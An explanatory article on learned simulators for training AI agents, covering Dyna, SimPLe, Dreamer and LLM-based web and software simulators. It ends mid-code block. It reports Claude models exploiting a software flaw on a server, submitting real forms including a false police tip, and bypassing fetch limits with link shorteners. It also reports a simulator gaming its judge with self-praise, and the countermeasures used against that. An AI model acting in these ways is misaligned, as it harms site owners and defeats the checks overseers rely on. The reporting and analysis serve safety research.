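# Learned simulators of websites, software and games for training AI agents

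## What is a learned simulator, and why not train on the real website or game?

A learned simulator is a model that predicts how a website, a program or a game would respond to an action. Researchers usually call it a "world model". It is "learned" because its rules come from training, whereas engineers write the physics of a flight simulator by hand. Developers use learned simulators to train AI agents, which are programs that take actions in an environment to complete a task, such as booking a hotel through a browser, changing a setting in an office program or playing a computer game. Today's agents are usually built on a large language model, and they learn much of what they do by trial and error. On a real website, each trial takes time, costs money and may do damage. Mistakes in a simulator harm nobody, but the agent may pick up habits that only work there.

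### One click in a web shop

Suppose a user with $60 of account credit at an online shop asks an agent to buy a blue kettle there. The agent searches, puts a $25 kettle in the cart, goes to the checkout page and clicks "Place order". The page changes to a confirmation with an order number. The shop also empties the cart, reduces the stock count for that kettle from 3 to 2, and lowers the account balance to $35, but the page doesn't show these changes.

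The shop, with its pages and the databases behind them, is the environment. Its state is everything that determines what happens next, including the stock count and the balance. The observation is the part that the agent sees, here the confirmation page. Many web agents do not look at a picture of the page at all; they read its accessibility tree, a text outline of the buttons, links and fields on the screen. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, write the split between state and observation as two functions:

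$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = \Omega(s_{t+1})$$

The action $a_t$, the click, turns the old state $s_t$ into a new one, and Ω picks out the visible part of the new state. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "state" more loosely, for the visible page itself. This does little harm until the agent opens its account page, which should show a balance of $35 even if the confirmation page didn't show it.

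The agent's policy is the rule, stored in its weights, that maps what it has seen so far to its next action. The rule usually assigns probabilities to actions, so the same agent on the same checkout page may click "Place order" one time and go back to compare prices the next. A rollout, or trajectory, is one sequence of observations and actions from start to finish. The agent receives a reward at the end, a number that grades the result, such as 1 if it ordered the right kettle and 0 if it did not.

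Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy on these grades. The agent produces many rollouts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions in the better ones more likely. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others. Chen and colleagues define an attempt's "advantage" as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the kettle succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update pushes the policy towards the two successes and, more gently, away from the six failures.

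This arithmetic limits where the agent can practise. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing, so hard tasks need a great many attempts before the first success. A wrong grade is worse, because if all eight fail but a faulty checker marks one as a success, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6, more than a real success got in the earlier group. The comparison is also fair only if all eight attempts began from the same state.

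### What goes wrong on the real thing

A live shop soon breaks that last condition. Each successful attempt spends $25, so after two of them the account holds $10 and the third must fail, however well the agent acts. GRPO would then penalise good behaviour. To prevent this, someone has to restore the balance, cart and stock before every attempt, and an ordinary website has no reset function. Chen and colleagues name the lack of a reliable reset as one of the main obstacles to training on real environments, along with irreversible actions such as deleting an item on a real site.

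Ding and colleagues give a similar list for the live web: unintended purchases, account changes and data submissions. They add that a site may load slowly, fail briefly or change its layout between attempts. If the shop times out just after a correct click on "Place order", the rollout ends with a reward of 0, and training makes the policy less likely to repeat that click.

Someone also has to determine whether the agent succeeded. If the task is to order one blue kettle to a given address, a confirmation page shows that the agent ordered something, but checking the item, quantity and address requires the shop's database, which an outside developer cannot read. People have to write a reliable check for each task and establish that the task is possible. Most environments therefore come with a fixed and fairly small set of tasks, while RL needs a wide range.

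The best recent evidence of how serious the harms are in practice comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It describes actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites and servers without anyone intending them, and sorts them into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

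One of these cases resembles the web-shop example. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to generate example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. In a separate incident, the model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. To the agent, a "Submit" button on a police form is much like "Place order" in a shop, since both are labelled buttons in a text outline followed by a thank-you page, and the difference lies in the part of the state that the agent does not see.

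Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The cut applies until Anthropic is confident that it can control its agents, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report. According to the same report, Anthropic conceded that its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended, is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

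These incidents happened in evaluations and internal use, so they are only indirect evidence about RL training. Training on live sites would probably be worse, because RL depends on trying actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict, and it repeats the attempts thousands of times. The Philadelphia assignment also looks much like a normal way of gathering practice data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text-based simulators, that the most direct way to collect such data is to send agents, sometimes ones that act at random, into the real environment and record what happens.

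### Why a private copy is only half an answer

The obvious remedy is to give the agent a private copy of a website to use instead of the live web. WebArena, a benchmark that many web-agent papers use, does this with working sites that a research team hosts on its own servers. They include a shop, a discussion forum and a site for collaborative programming, and the agent has 812 tasks to carry out on them. Nobody loses money if the agent makes a mistaken purchase. WebArena also checks whether the agent achieved the right result, without requiring a particular sequence of clicks.

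A training run needs many copies of its environment running at the same time, which is hard to achieve with real websites and games. These environments often need Docker, which packages a program with everything it depends on, or a virtual machine, which is an entire computer emulated in software. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built an RL pipeline for WebArena as a baseline for DreamGym, their learned simulator. After what they call extensive engineering effort, they could operate only four servers, and so at most four sessions in parallel.

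The baseline used 80,000 real steps. Rollouts often have about ten steps, so this was roughly 8,000 rollouts, or about 2,000 run one after another in each of the four browser sessions. The experiments had twelve nodes of A100 and H100 graphics processors available, so the browser sessions slowed the training, rather than a lack of computing power.

The team also had to restart the servers by hand and reset the environments before each new pass through the training tasks. Tasks ran in sequence, so within a pass, changes made during one task presumably carried over to the next. Some rollouts failed to execute properly, and WebArena's checker graded some tasks wrongly, as other groups had already reported. Chen and colleagues kept all of these rollouts in the training data, so the baseline learned partly from wrong grades.

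The limit of four servers applied to one team, and a company with more engineers could surely run more. Ding and colleagues discuss several web agents, including WebRL and WebAgent-R1, that other groups trained with RL on real interaction, and they credit this work with substantial gains. Chen and colleagues count only WebArena as unready for RL. Two other environments in their experiments, the shopping benchmark WebShop and ALFWorld, in which the agent does household chores through text commands, support RL well enough but are expensive. Many games are at least as suitable, since a game engine can usually restart on demand and already tracks the score. The case for a learned simulator is therefore strongest for live websites and for software in which actions have lasting effects. For a game that runs quickly on one machine, the case has to rest on something else, such as the cost of very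 large numbers of rollouts.

### What a simulator computes

A simulator takes the place of the shop in the loop. The agent sends it an action and gets a page back, and usually a reward as well. Written as a function, with $q$ for the task:

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1},\, r_{t+1}) = M(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t, a_t;\, q)$$

The hat marks a prediction. The simulator takes the history of observations and actions, up to and including the latest action, and predicts the next observation and the reward. DreamGym has this form, except that it also receives similar examples from earlier recordings and writes out a chain of reasoning before predicting.

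The simulator is given the history because it has no database. When the agent opens its account page after the purchase, the simulator can get the correct balance only by finding the $60 and the $25 earlier in the rollout and subtracting. The simulator in *DynaWeb*, however, predicts the next page from only the current page and the action. If neither the balance nor the price appears on the current page, such a model can produce a plausible account page with the wrong balance.

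A learned simulator removes most of the difficulties of real environments. The agent spends nobody's credit. Resetting means giving the model the same starting page again, so all eight attempts at buying the kettle can begin from an identical observation. The number of parallel sessions depends on how many copies of the model the hardware can serve. Checking success is still difficult, because in both DreamGym and DynaWeb a language model decides whether the imagined purchase counts as a success, and that grade is a prediction that may be wrong. Both simulators also still depend on real websites, since they learned from recordings of agents using them.

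There are three main ways to build the function. A language model can write the next screen as text. Given the checkout page and the click, for example, it produces the accessibility tree of a confirmation page. Ding and colleagues describe theirs as a "learned web server". A video model can draw the next frame as an image, given the preceding frames and the latest key press or mouse movement. This suits games and desktops, where much depends on what the screen looks like. Finally, a language model can write a program that a computer then runs, such as a small shop with the cart, the stock and the balance as variables. Li and colleagues call the language model the "author" of such a world model. The program subtracts $25 from the balance in the same way every time, provided that the language model wrote the subtraction correctly.

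### Practising and consulting

An agent can train in a simulator, or it can consult the same simulator before acting. In training, the agent places thousands of simulated orders while the training algorithm changes its weights, and it then works in the real shop without the simulator. In the second use, the agent's weights are fixed and it is on the real checkout page. It uses the simulator to predict the pages that would follow from "Place order" and "Apply coupon", compares them, and then makes one real click. Ding and colleagues observe that most earlier work on web simulators used them either in this second way or to write example rollouts for the agent to copy, and they set out to make the simulator an environment for RL.

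Consulting the simulator adds computation to every decision for as long as the agent is in use, whereas practising in it takes computation only during training. But the simulator's errors can do more lasting harm when the agent practises in it. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that "Place order" works with an empty address field. An agent that consults it may make one bad click, then correct itself when the real shop shows an error message. An agent that has practised on thousands of such orders may have learned to skip the address.

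## How does Dyna-style training mix real and imagined experience?

An agent that practises in a simulator can still spend part of its training in the real environment. It takes a few real steps, uses the results to correct the simulator, and then takes many more steps in the simulator before it acts for real again. The computer scientist Richard Sutton worked out this arrangement around 1990 and named it Dyna. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, describes a single process that runs alternately on the world and on a learned model of the world. The loop goes like this:

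1. The agent acts in the real environment and receives the next state and a reward.
2. It uses the result to adjust its estimate of how good that action was.
3. It also stores the result in the model: this action, in this state, led to that next state and that reward.
4. It picks a state and an action, reads the outcome off the model, and adjusts its estimate as if the step had really happened. It does this k times.
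5. It goes back to the real environment with the improved estimates.

The experience in step 4 is "imagined". The learning rule is the same for real and imagined steps, so the agent needs no separate method for learning from the model. In the version called Dyna-Q, the rule is Q-learning. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the future reward from taking that action there. When the action leads to a new state s′ and a reward r, the agent updates the number:

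$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

The learning rate β sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount γ reduces the value of a reward for each step the agent waits for it.

### Three pages and one purchase

Suppose buying the kettle takes three clicks, which lead from Home to Results, then to Product, then to Done. The last click earns a reward of 1, and the others earn nothing. The discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and every estimate starts at 0.

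In the first real episode, the click on Home leads to Results, where every estimate is still 0, so the estimate for that click stays at 0. The estimate for the click on Results stays at 0 for the same reason. The click on Product earns the reward, and its estimate rises to 1. The agent has now learned which click to make on the product page, but not how to reach that page.

But the model has stored all three clicks. An imagined click on Results leads to Product, which is now worth 1, so the estimate for Results becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An imagined click on Home then makes the estimate for Home 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

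| Value of the right click on | Home | Results | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one real episode | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After imagining the click on Results | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After imagining the click on Home | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Plain Q-learning would reach the same values after two more real purchases, but the user's credit covers only two kettles. The second episode would correct the value of Results, and the third would correct the value of Home.

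The order of the imagined clicks matters. If the agent imagines the click on Home before the one on Results, it learns nothing from the Home click, because Results is still worth 0. An agent that picks among the three stored clicks at random needs six imagined steps on average to fill in the table, which is acceptable when each step takes little compute.

### When the model is out of date

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested the idea on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward of 1 at the goal. He compared agents that took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for every real one. The agent with 100 generally found the shortest path and followed it by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal, as in the kettle example, while the agent with 100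 had worked out a route from the goal most of the way back to its current position.

Sutton then changed the maze during training. In one experiment, he blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The Dyna-Q agents found the detour after about 800 steps, while an agent using an older version of Dyna collected almost no further reward. In another, he left the known path open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only one agent found it. The others had models that lacked the shortcut, and because the old path still worked, their real experience never contradicted those models.

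The successful agent received an exploration bonus for each action, which grew with the square root of the time since it had last tried that action for real. The bonus also applied in imagined steps, so the agent could plan a route towards actions it had not tried for a long time. Before the shortcut opened, this exploration made the agent earn slightly less reward than it could have. The real data used to train a website simulator likewise has to include actions that the current policy would not choose, or some of the simulator's errors will go uncorrected.

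Sutton's 1991 summary, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, calls models "ofttimes incorrect". It also says that no planning takes place between perceiving and acting, so a Dyna agent practises in its model rather than consulting it before each action. Sutton's own experiments were easy in that the agent always knew its exact state and the maze was small enough for a table to hold everything, with at most 54 states and four actions in each.

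### SimPLe: imagining the whole screen

An Atari game has too many possible screens to list in a table, so Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, 2019) kept the Dyna loop but replaced the table with a neural network that predicts video. Their system, SimPLe, takes the last four frames and the agent's action, and outputs the next frame and the reward.

The agent first plays at random to collect training data for the network. It then practises inside the network for 800,000 steps or more and plays another 6,400 steps of the real game. This cycle runs 15 times. In total, the agent takes 102,400 real steps, a little under two hours of play, and 15.2 million imagined steps, or about 148 for each real one.

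Small errors grow in a video model, a problem Sutton's table did not have, because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Kaiser and colleagues therefore cut the imagined rollouts to 50 steps and started each from a randomly chosen frame of real play. At the cut-off, they used an estimate of future reward in place of the rest of the game. Rollouts of 25 steps worked about as well, and rollouts of 100 steps slightly worse. On the game Seaquest, 1,000-step rollouts without the random starting points did much worse. MBPO, a later algorithm for controlling simulated robots, is built around short rollouts that start from real states.

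The network also had to predict small objects accurately. In Pong, the ball covers a tiny part of the screen, so training that minimises the average error over all pixels can mostly improve predictions of the background. Kaiser and colleagues stopped counting a pixel's error once the network predicted that pixel with more than 97% confidence, which they describe as crucial.

The SimPLe paper compares SimPLe on 26 games with Rainbow, a strong algorithm that learns from real play alone. On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much real play to match SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as much. But other researchers then tuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, and in the later version of the paper each method is ahead on 13 games. PPO, which also learns without a model, had caught up with SimPLe by 500,000 real steps. These results are good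 evidence that a policy trained mostly on predicted video can work in the real game, but much weaker evidence that the predicted video reduced the amount of real play needed.

### Dreamer: imagining without pictures

SimPLe has to generate every imagined frame, although the agent needs only the information relevant to choosing its actions. Dreamer, a series of agents that began in 2019, instead predicts in a latent space, a compressed description of the situation that the network learns. Ha and Schmidhuber's "World Models" had already used this idea in two simple games.

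The first part of Dreamer consists of an encoder and a dynamics model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, write them for the third version as:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image on the screen, $z_t$ is a short code for it, and $h_t$ is a running memory of what has happened so far. The encoder q produces the code using the image, while the dynamics predictor p predicts it from memory alone. Training reduces the difference between the two. When the agent imagines, the predicted code $\hat{z}_t$ replaces the encoder's code, so the sequence can continue without images.

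In the second version, the code consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, while the image has 4,096 pixels. During training, a decoder reconstructs the image from the code and the memory, so together they must retain what was on the screen. Imagined rollouts don't use the decoder, and one graphics processor can run 2,500 of them at once.

The second part is a reward predictor, which estimates the reward from the code and the memory. A similar predictor estimates whether the episode has ended.

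The third part is an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. Starting from real recorded states, it acts inside the latent model for 15 steps, or 16 in the third version. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each imagined state, including everything after the rollout stops. The second version trains both on a target that works backwards from the end of the rollout:

$$V_t = \hat{r}_t + \hat{\gamma}_t\Big((1-\lambda)\,v(\hat{z}_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}\Big)$$

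Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the predicted reward, $\hat{\gamma}_t$ is the discount, which drops towards zero where the model predicts the end of the episode, and v is the critic's estimate. With λ at 0, the target has the same form as in the kettle example, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Dreamer sets λ to 0.95, so the target relies mostly on the imagined rewards, and the critic matters most at the cut-off. It matters a great deal there because 16 steps are less than a second of play in the computer game Minecraft.

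### What each version achieved

*Dream to Control* (Hafner et al., 2019) tested the first version of Dreamer on 20 tasks in which an agent moves a simulated body, such as a walking figure, and sees only camera images. Dreamer averaged 823 points out of a possible 1,000 after 5 million real steps. D4PG, the best algorithm without a model, had averaged 786 after 100 million. PlaNet, which learns the same world model but uses it to plan each action, reached 332. At least on these tasks, training the agent on imagined experience worked better than planning with the model, and Dreamer trained in about a quarter of the time PlaNet took.

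*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) tested the second version, DreamerV2, on 55 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 1, DreamerV2's median score was 2.15, compared with 1.47 for Rainbow and 1.29 for IQN, two algorithms without a model. The agent practised on 468 billion imagined states and received 50 million real inputs, a ratio of nearly 10,000 to 1. Training each agent took 10 days on one processor. The paper reports that SimPLe took 40 processor-days to train on a fiftieth as many game frames.

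DreamerV2, however, used 200 million frames of real play per game, which is more than five weeks, compared with two hours for SimPLe. Its latent rollouts, which take little compute, let it score higher than competing agents with the same amount of real experience.

Compression can also lose small but important details. DreamerV2 did poorly in Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that its compressed code left out the ball, which occupies a single pixel, because a decoder can redraw nearly the whole screen correctly without it. Still, the agent depended on learning from images. When they removed that training signal from a slightly earlier version of the agent, its median score fell from 1.64 to 0.04.

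DreamerV3 runs with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari to robot control. Its best-known result is finding diamonds in Minecraft, which requires first obtaining a long series of other items and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, reports that every trained agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples. Each agent used one processor for nine days, while an earlier system, VPT, used 720 processors for nine days as well as recordings of human players. The experiment did make the task easier by sparing the agents from holding a key down for a long time to break a block. The 100 million steps amount to about 58 days of game time, which is practical in Minecraft but would not be on a live website. Dreamer 4, described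 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learns the diamond task from a fixed set of recordings, without practicing in the game.

### When the agent is a language model

DynaWeb uses much of this design. Ding and colleagues mix recordings of real web sessions with imagined rollouts, which start at random points in real sessions, much as in SimPLe. But their simulator predicts in observation space, writing out the next page as text. This suits a policy that is itself a language model, since it can read the page without the extra training it would need to use another network's latent codes. Developers can also read the page and spot errors, such as a wrong balance.

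The simulator shares SimPLe's drawback of having to generate the whole observation at every step, whereas Dreamer only updates a short code. Small details also remain a problem. A price is only a few characters in a long page, just as the ball in Pong is only a few pixels, so a simulator can predict almost all of the text correctly and still get the price wrong.

Sutton's Dyna-Q agents began by assuming that an untried action would change nothing and earn nothing. A pretrained language model has already learned from a great deal of text about shops and software, so it can predict a plausible result for "Apply coupon" even if no recorded agent ever clicked it. But this knowledge is about shops in general, so the model still needs real data to learn whether a particular shop accepts two coupons on the same order. Ding and colleagues found that training a general-purpose language model on web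 recordings made it a better simulator.

The rewards also differ. Atari games award points along the way, and Dreamer predicts a reward at every step. A web agent gets a single reward at the end, which Ding and colleagues apply to the whole rollout. If an agent searches for a kettle, opens the returns policy, then goes back and buys the kettle, the detour gets as much credit as the purchase. There is also no critic to estimate the later reward when a rollout is cut short. An imagined rollout therefore has to reach the end of the task to earn a reward, so it must either begin near the end or depend on the simulator staying accurate throughout.

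## How does a language model imitate a website, a terminal or a phone?

A language model imitates software by writing the text that the software would show. For a website, this text is the accessibility tree of the next page; for a terminal, the output of a command; and for a phone, an outline of the buttons and fields on the screen. A general-purpose model can do this from a prompt alone. Developers who want more accuracy have to choose the model's input and output, then train it on recordings of real software.

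### The whole page or only the change

Suppose the agent clicks "Add to cart" on the kettle's page. A simulator that predicts the whole page writes all of it again, with one difference:

```
heading "Blue kettle, 1.7 litres"
text "$25"
text "3 in stock"
button "Add to cart"
link "Cart (1)"
... several hundred more lines of menus, reviews and related products
```

A simulator that predicts only the change writes a single line:

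```
link "Cart (0)" becomes "Cart (1)"
```

Li and colleagues point out that accessibility trees often run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but a typical click changes only a handful of elements. Copying the rest takes time and can introduce errors. If a model copies each token correctly 99.99% of the time, a 3,000-token page still has about a one in four chance of containing an error. Training on whole pages also mostly rewards accurate copying, much as training on whole Pong frames mostly rewarded an accurate background.

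Describing only what changed loses its advantage when a click leads to a new page. After a click on "Place order", nearly everything on the screen is different, so a complete description of the change is as long as the confirmation page. A short description, such as "the shop confirms the order", leaves out the order number and delivery date, which the agent may need later. In tests of WebDreamer, a simulator that agents consult before acting, short descriptions worked about as well as full pages for judging the next few actions, but they got worse fastest as the simulation went on. Predicting the whole screen works best when screens are small. Li and colleagues report about 99% accuracy per step in two text-based worlds, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

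Ding and colleagues combine the two approaches in a simulator that describes the change in words, then applies it to the current page to write out the next one. They trained it only on the descriptions, which another language model had written by comparing real pages before and after each action. The agent gets a complete page to act on, but the simulator still has to copy the parts that didn't change. *StateCraft* (2026) applies predicted changes to a stored description of the interface, which then guides a video model as it draws the screen.

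*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) lets the simulator describe the next page in any form. A judge, itself a language model, reads the prediction and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action from the same starting point. The simulator is rewarded if the judge can pick the right page from the prediction alone. For "Add to cart", a note that the cart now holds one kettle would be enough. Such notes are useful for comparing possible actions, but an agent can't practise on them because they contain no buttons to click.

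### What the simulator sees, and whether it reasons first

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists five earlier trained web simulators. Three of them, like DynaWeb's simulator, see only the latest page, so they can lose track of details such as an account balance. Reading the full history avoids this but takes a lot of computation. The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reads the whole session so far to predict each response. In its RL data, that history averages about 19,000 tokens and the response is a few hundred to a few thousand, so most of the computation goes into reading.

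As a middle course, *MemWM* (2026) extracts lasting facts and rules from the history, stores them in a memory, and retrieves the relevant ones before each prediction. In the shop example, the memory might hold the $60 of credit and the $25 purchase. This keeps the input short, but the simulator loses any fact that was never stored.

Some responses also take several steps of inference. In one example from Zuo and colleagues, the agent requests a page from a web server on its own machine and passes the result to a program that formats it. The simulator infers that the server never started because the machine lacks the software to run it, so the request returns nothing and the formatter prints a particular error about empty input. A model that answers immediately could easily invent a normal-looking page. But reasoning first made responses take about four to five times as long in *Masked Diffusion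 Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026).

A simulator can also retrieve reference material. DreamGym retrieves similar recorded steps, and *R-WoM* (2025) retrieves software tutorials. *R-WoM* also tested whether language models could tell the real next screen from a similar one in the same session. They were right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, *R-WoM* reports that its simulations stayed useful for up to three steps with the tutorials, then deteriorated. A retrieved recording supplies concrete detail, but it can mislead the simulator if, for example, the simulated shop treats coupons differently from the recorded one.

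### WebWorld: collecting recordings on the open web

Simulators of more varied environments need more data. According to Li and colleagues, simulators of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld stopped improving after about 20,000 trajectories, while a simulator of WebShop, a single shop far less varied than the open web, was still improving at 70,000.

Xiao and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University, collected recordings for WebWorld in three ways. Programs that clicked and typed at random on public websites produced about 294,000 short recordings. Language-model agents that set their own goals, such as exploring every section of a site, produced 38,000 longer ones. Other agents carried out specific tasks, and the team kept the 94,000 successful attempts. Random clicking takes few resources and covers many sites, while the agents' recordings look more like the sessions the simulator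 will have to imitate.

These three groups add up to only about 426,000 items, although the team describes the dataset as more than a million real-world trajectories. Roughly 548,000 of the remaining items are ordinary chat, question-and-answer data and descriptions of page changes, which help the model keep its general language skills. The three groups still make up about four fifths of the data in gigabytes.

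WebWorld predicts whole pages from up to 30 turns of history. Its smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, took four days to train on 16 graphics processors. Two more hours of training on only 1,000 worked examples taught it to reason before answering. Using 10,000 examples gave no further improvement. The same examples helped a model without the earlier training much less, which suggests that they mainly taught WebWorld to use what it had already learned about websites.

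To produce practice data for agents, the team took a task such as booking a flight to London on 15 March and turned it into a vague goal, such as booking a flight somewhere. An agent pursued the vague goal in WebWorld, and a language model then wrote a specific task based on what had happened, so that the task would fit the pages WebWorld had invented. The agent attempted the specific task, and the team kept only the successful attempts, 8,000 in all.

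Training on these attempts raised the success rate of the language model Qwen3-8B on WebArena from 9.8% to 20.7%. The larger Qwen3-14B went from 15.1% to 24.3%, close to the 26.6% of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The smaller model improved most on the discussion forum, from 5.0% to 23.3%, but both models did slightly worse on a group of miscellaneous tasks. Xiao and colleagues compared each model only with its own earlier performance, so we can't tell whether training on 8,000 real attempts would have helped more.

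They also report that WebWorld is too optimistic and tends to generate outcomes that suit the agent's action. This may be partly because the task recordings include only successes and the team deleted every step in which the page did not visibly change. Zuo and colleagues, who used a similar filter for screens, explain that such steps are often caused by a slow connection and teach a simulator to copy the old screen whatever the agent does. But the filter also removes clicks that really have no effect, so the training data contains few examples of buttons that do nothing.

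### Qwen-AgentWorld: one simulator for seven kinds of software

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-AgentWorld in June 2026. It imitates web browsers, Android phones, desktop computers, terminals, search engines, programming tools, and services that agents call through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It handles all of them as text. For example, when an agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone, the simulator writes the next screen as HTML, which a browser can display.

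The team gathered more than 10 million trajectories. Most of the controlled data came from its own servers, where agents worked continuously on automatically generated tasks. The team also used public recordings, such as terminal sessions, and trajectories left over from training earlier Qwen models. Training had three stages.

**Continued pretraining** taught the model what software does by training it to predict the next token of recorded sessions, as it had already learned to do with general text. The training data also included texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's records system, for example, requires some medical knowledge.

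Many recorded responses teach little, since the tool only repeats the request. Later steps may depend on these responses, so the team left them in the input but excluded most of their tokens from the training loss, the error that training reduces. A program decides which responses to exclude by comparing the set of words in the action, A, with the set in the response, O:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap O|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{|O \setminus A|}{|O|}$$

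It also uses the relative length of the two texts and another measure of their similarity. Applied to some invented shop commands, the rules give:

| Action | Response | Overlap | Novelty | Tokens used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open order 1042 | order 1042: blue kettle, $25, arriving Tuesday | 67% | 71% | 100% |
| add kettle to cart | kettle added to cart | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| add kettle to cart | kettle not added to cart | 75% | 40% | 10% |

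The rules work for any tool without hand labelling, but they count new words and ignore their meaning. In the last row, the shop refuses the request. A simulator should learn to produce such refusals, but training still skips 90% of the response.

**Fine-tuning** taught the model to reason before it predicts. For each of 10,250 recorded steps, a general-purpose model wrote three chains of reasoning, each ending in a prediction, and a judge chose the best. The 7,094 steps whose best chain met a quality threshold became the training examples. Only 179 of them involved MCP tools, compared with more than 1,500 each for the web and the terminal.

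**Reinforcement learning** then rewarded the simulator for accurate predictions. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality, for a total of 5 to 25. Details that followed from the history, such as the $35 balance, had to be correct, but any plausible value was accepted for unpredictable details, such as the order number on the confirmation page.

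For some of the data, a short program could check the prediction and give it a score of either 0 or 25. The team mixed the judge's scores and the program's at a ratio of 9 to 1. If that means a weighted average, a prediction that the judge scores at 20 gets 20.5 when it passes the check and 18 when it fails. Judges can assess almost any response but make mistakes, while the programs give a definite result on the few things they can check.

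Together, the three stages raised the larger model's average on AgentWorldBench, the team's own fidelity test, from 54.7 to 58.7 out of 100. In a separate experiment, RL on terminal sessions alone also improved predictions for search, programming tools and MCP services, so the model seems to have learned something more general than how a terminal formats its output. Of the five qualities, factual accuracy improved most during RL but remained the weakest.

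### When the simulator learns to please its judge

The team settled on this reward after others had failed. One was a "Turing test", in which the judge decided whether a response could have come from the real software. Training barely improved the simulator, because the reward became unreliable just as predictions became good. If eight predictions are all nearly identical to the real page, the judge has to choose more or less at random. Suppose it accepts four and rejects four. The accepted ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the update pushes the simulator towards four predictions that are hardly any better than the other four.

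In another version, the judge assessed whether the new prediction was closer to the real response than one from the simulator before RL. This worked, but slowly, because a yes-or-no answer contains little information and the judge gave inconsistent answers when both predictions were plausible. Training also collapsed when the team used several steps from the same trajectory as separate examples, because these shared most of their text. Using one step per trajectory solved that problem.

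Even with the five-part score, the simulator learned to raise its reward without becoming more accurate. It added praise to its own output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. An agent practising in such a simulator would read that its form had been filled in correctly even if it had left the address blank.

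Zuo and colleagues took three countermeasures:

- The checking programs supplied part of the reward, and praise has no effect on them.
- The judge classified the parts of each response by how closely they had to match the real one. Where the text had to match exactly, added praise earned nothing.
- The simulator had to put its prediction between markers, and only the marked text went to the judge. Praise in its reasoning could therefore not influence the score.

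These measures leave some room for praise, because programs check only some of the data and the judge still accepts anything plausible in parts of a response.

Li and colleagues describe a reward, BehR, that doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. It compares how likely a fixed agent is to take the next recorded action after seeing the predicted page and after seeing the real one. The smaller the difference, the higher the reward. Suppose the recorded action is a click on a blue kettle in a page of search results. If the predicted page matches the real one except that the kettle is missing, the agent can't click on it and the simulator loses reward. However, the reward covers only details that affect this agent's next action. Another agent might need the delivery date that the first one ignored.

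### Learning from programs as they run

Web recordings show only the visible part of the state. For a program, developers can record the hidden part as well. Meta's Code World Model, described by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, learned from 120 million functions in the programming language Python, with a record of the variables after each line. For a kettle purchase, such a record might read:

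```
balance = 60                 {"balance": 60}
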